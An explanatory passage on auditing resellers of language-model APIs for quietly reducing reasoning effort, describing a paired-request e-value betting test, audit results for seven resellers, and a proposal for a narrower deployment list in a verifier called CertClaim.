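Reduced reasoning effort may be the most expensive change that a broad list hides. The list for Qwen3.5-27B includes deployments with reasoning off, and the lists for the GPT models include low and medium effort. An operator that sells thorough reasoning but delivers little therefore passes by design, because the model is still the claimed one. The operator can save a lot this way, since high effort often uses several times as many reasoning tokens as low effort.

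Zhang and colleagues test for this separately. They send a service the same problem twice in random order, once at the effort the customer paid for and once at a lower effort, and score both answers. If the service treats the two requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be better, so a bet on the paid answer is fair. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of their money multiplies it by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. Averaged over all f from 0 to 1, seven wins in a row multiply the money by (2⁸ − 1)/8, or about 32. The service passes because this e-value is above 20. The test needs no reference copy, and an unknown but constant system prompt affects both requests.

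The null hypothesis is that the operator cheats, so the 5% significance level limits the chance of certifying a dishonest service but doesn't limit the chance of failing an honest one. Of 89 audits of seven resellers, 69 passed. Zhang and colleagues classified nine of the failures as cases where the service used less effort than the customer had paid for, and the other 11 as cases where it used more than the customer had requested.

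Some of these failures are weak evidence of cheating. For GPT-6.1 Sol, one reseller scored 0.90 at the paid effort and 0.70 at the lower effort, while another scored 0.90 and 0.72. The study labeled the first a downgrade and the second an upgrade, although an unaltered connection had similar scores of 0.95 and 0.67.

A shorter list would let CertClaim check reasoning effort as well. If a customer pays for high effort, the list for that service should contain only high-effort deployments, with any system prompts and precisions the price covers. An operator that switched to low effort would then be outside the null, and the verifier could detect the switch if it affected the agent's behavior enough.
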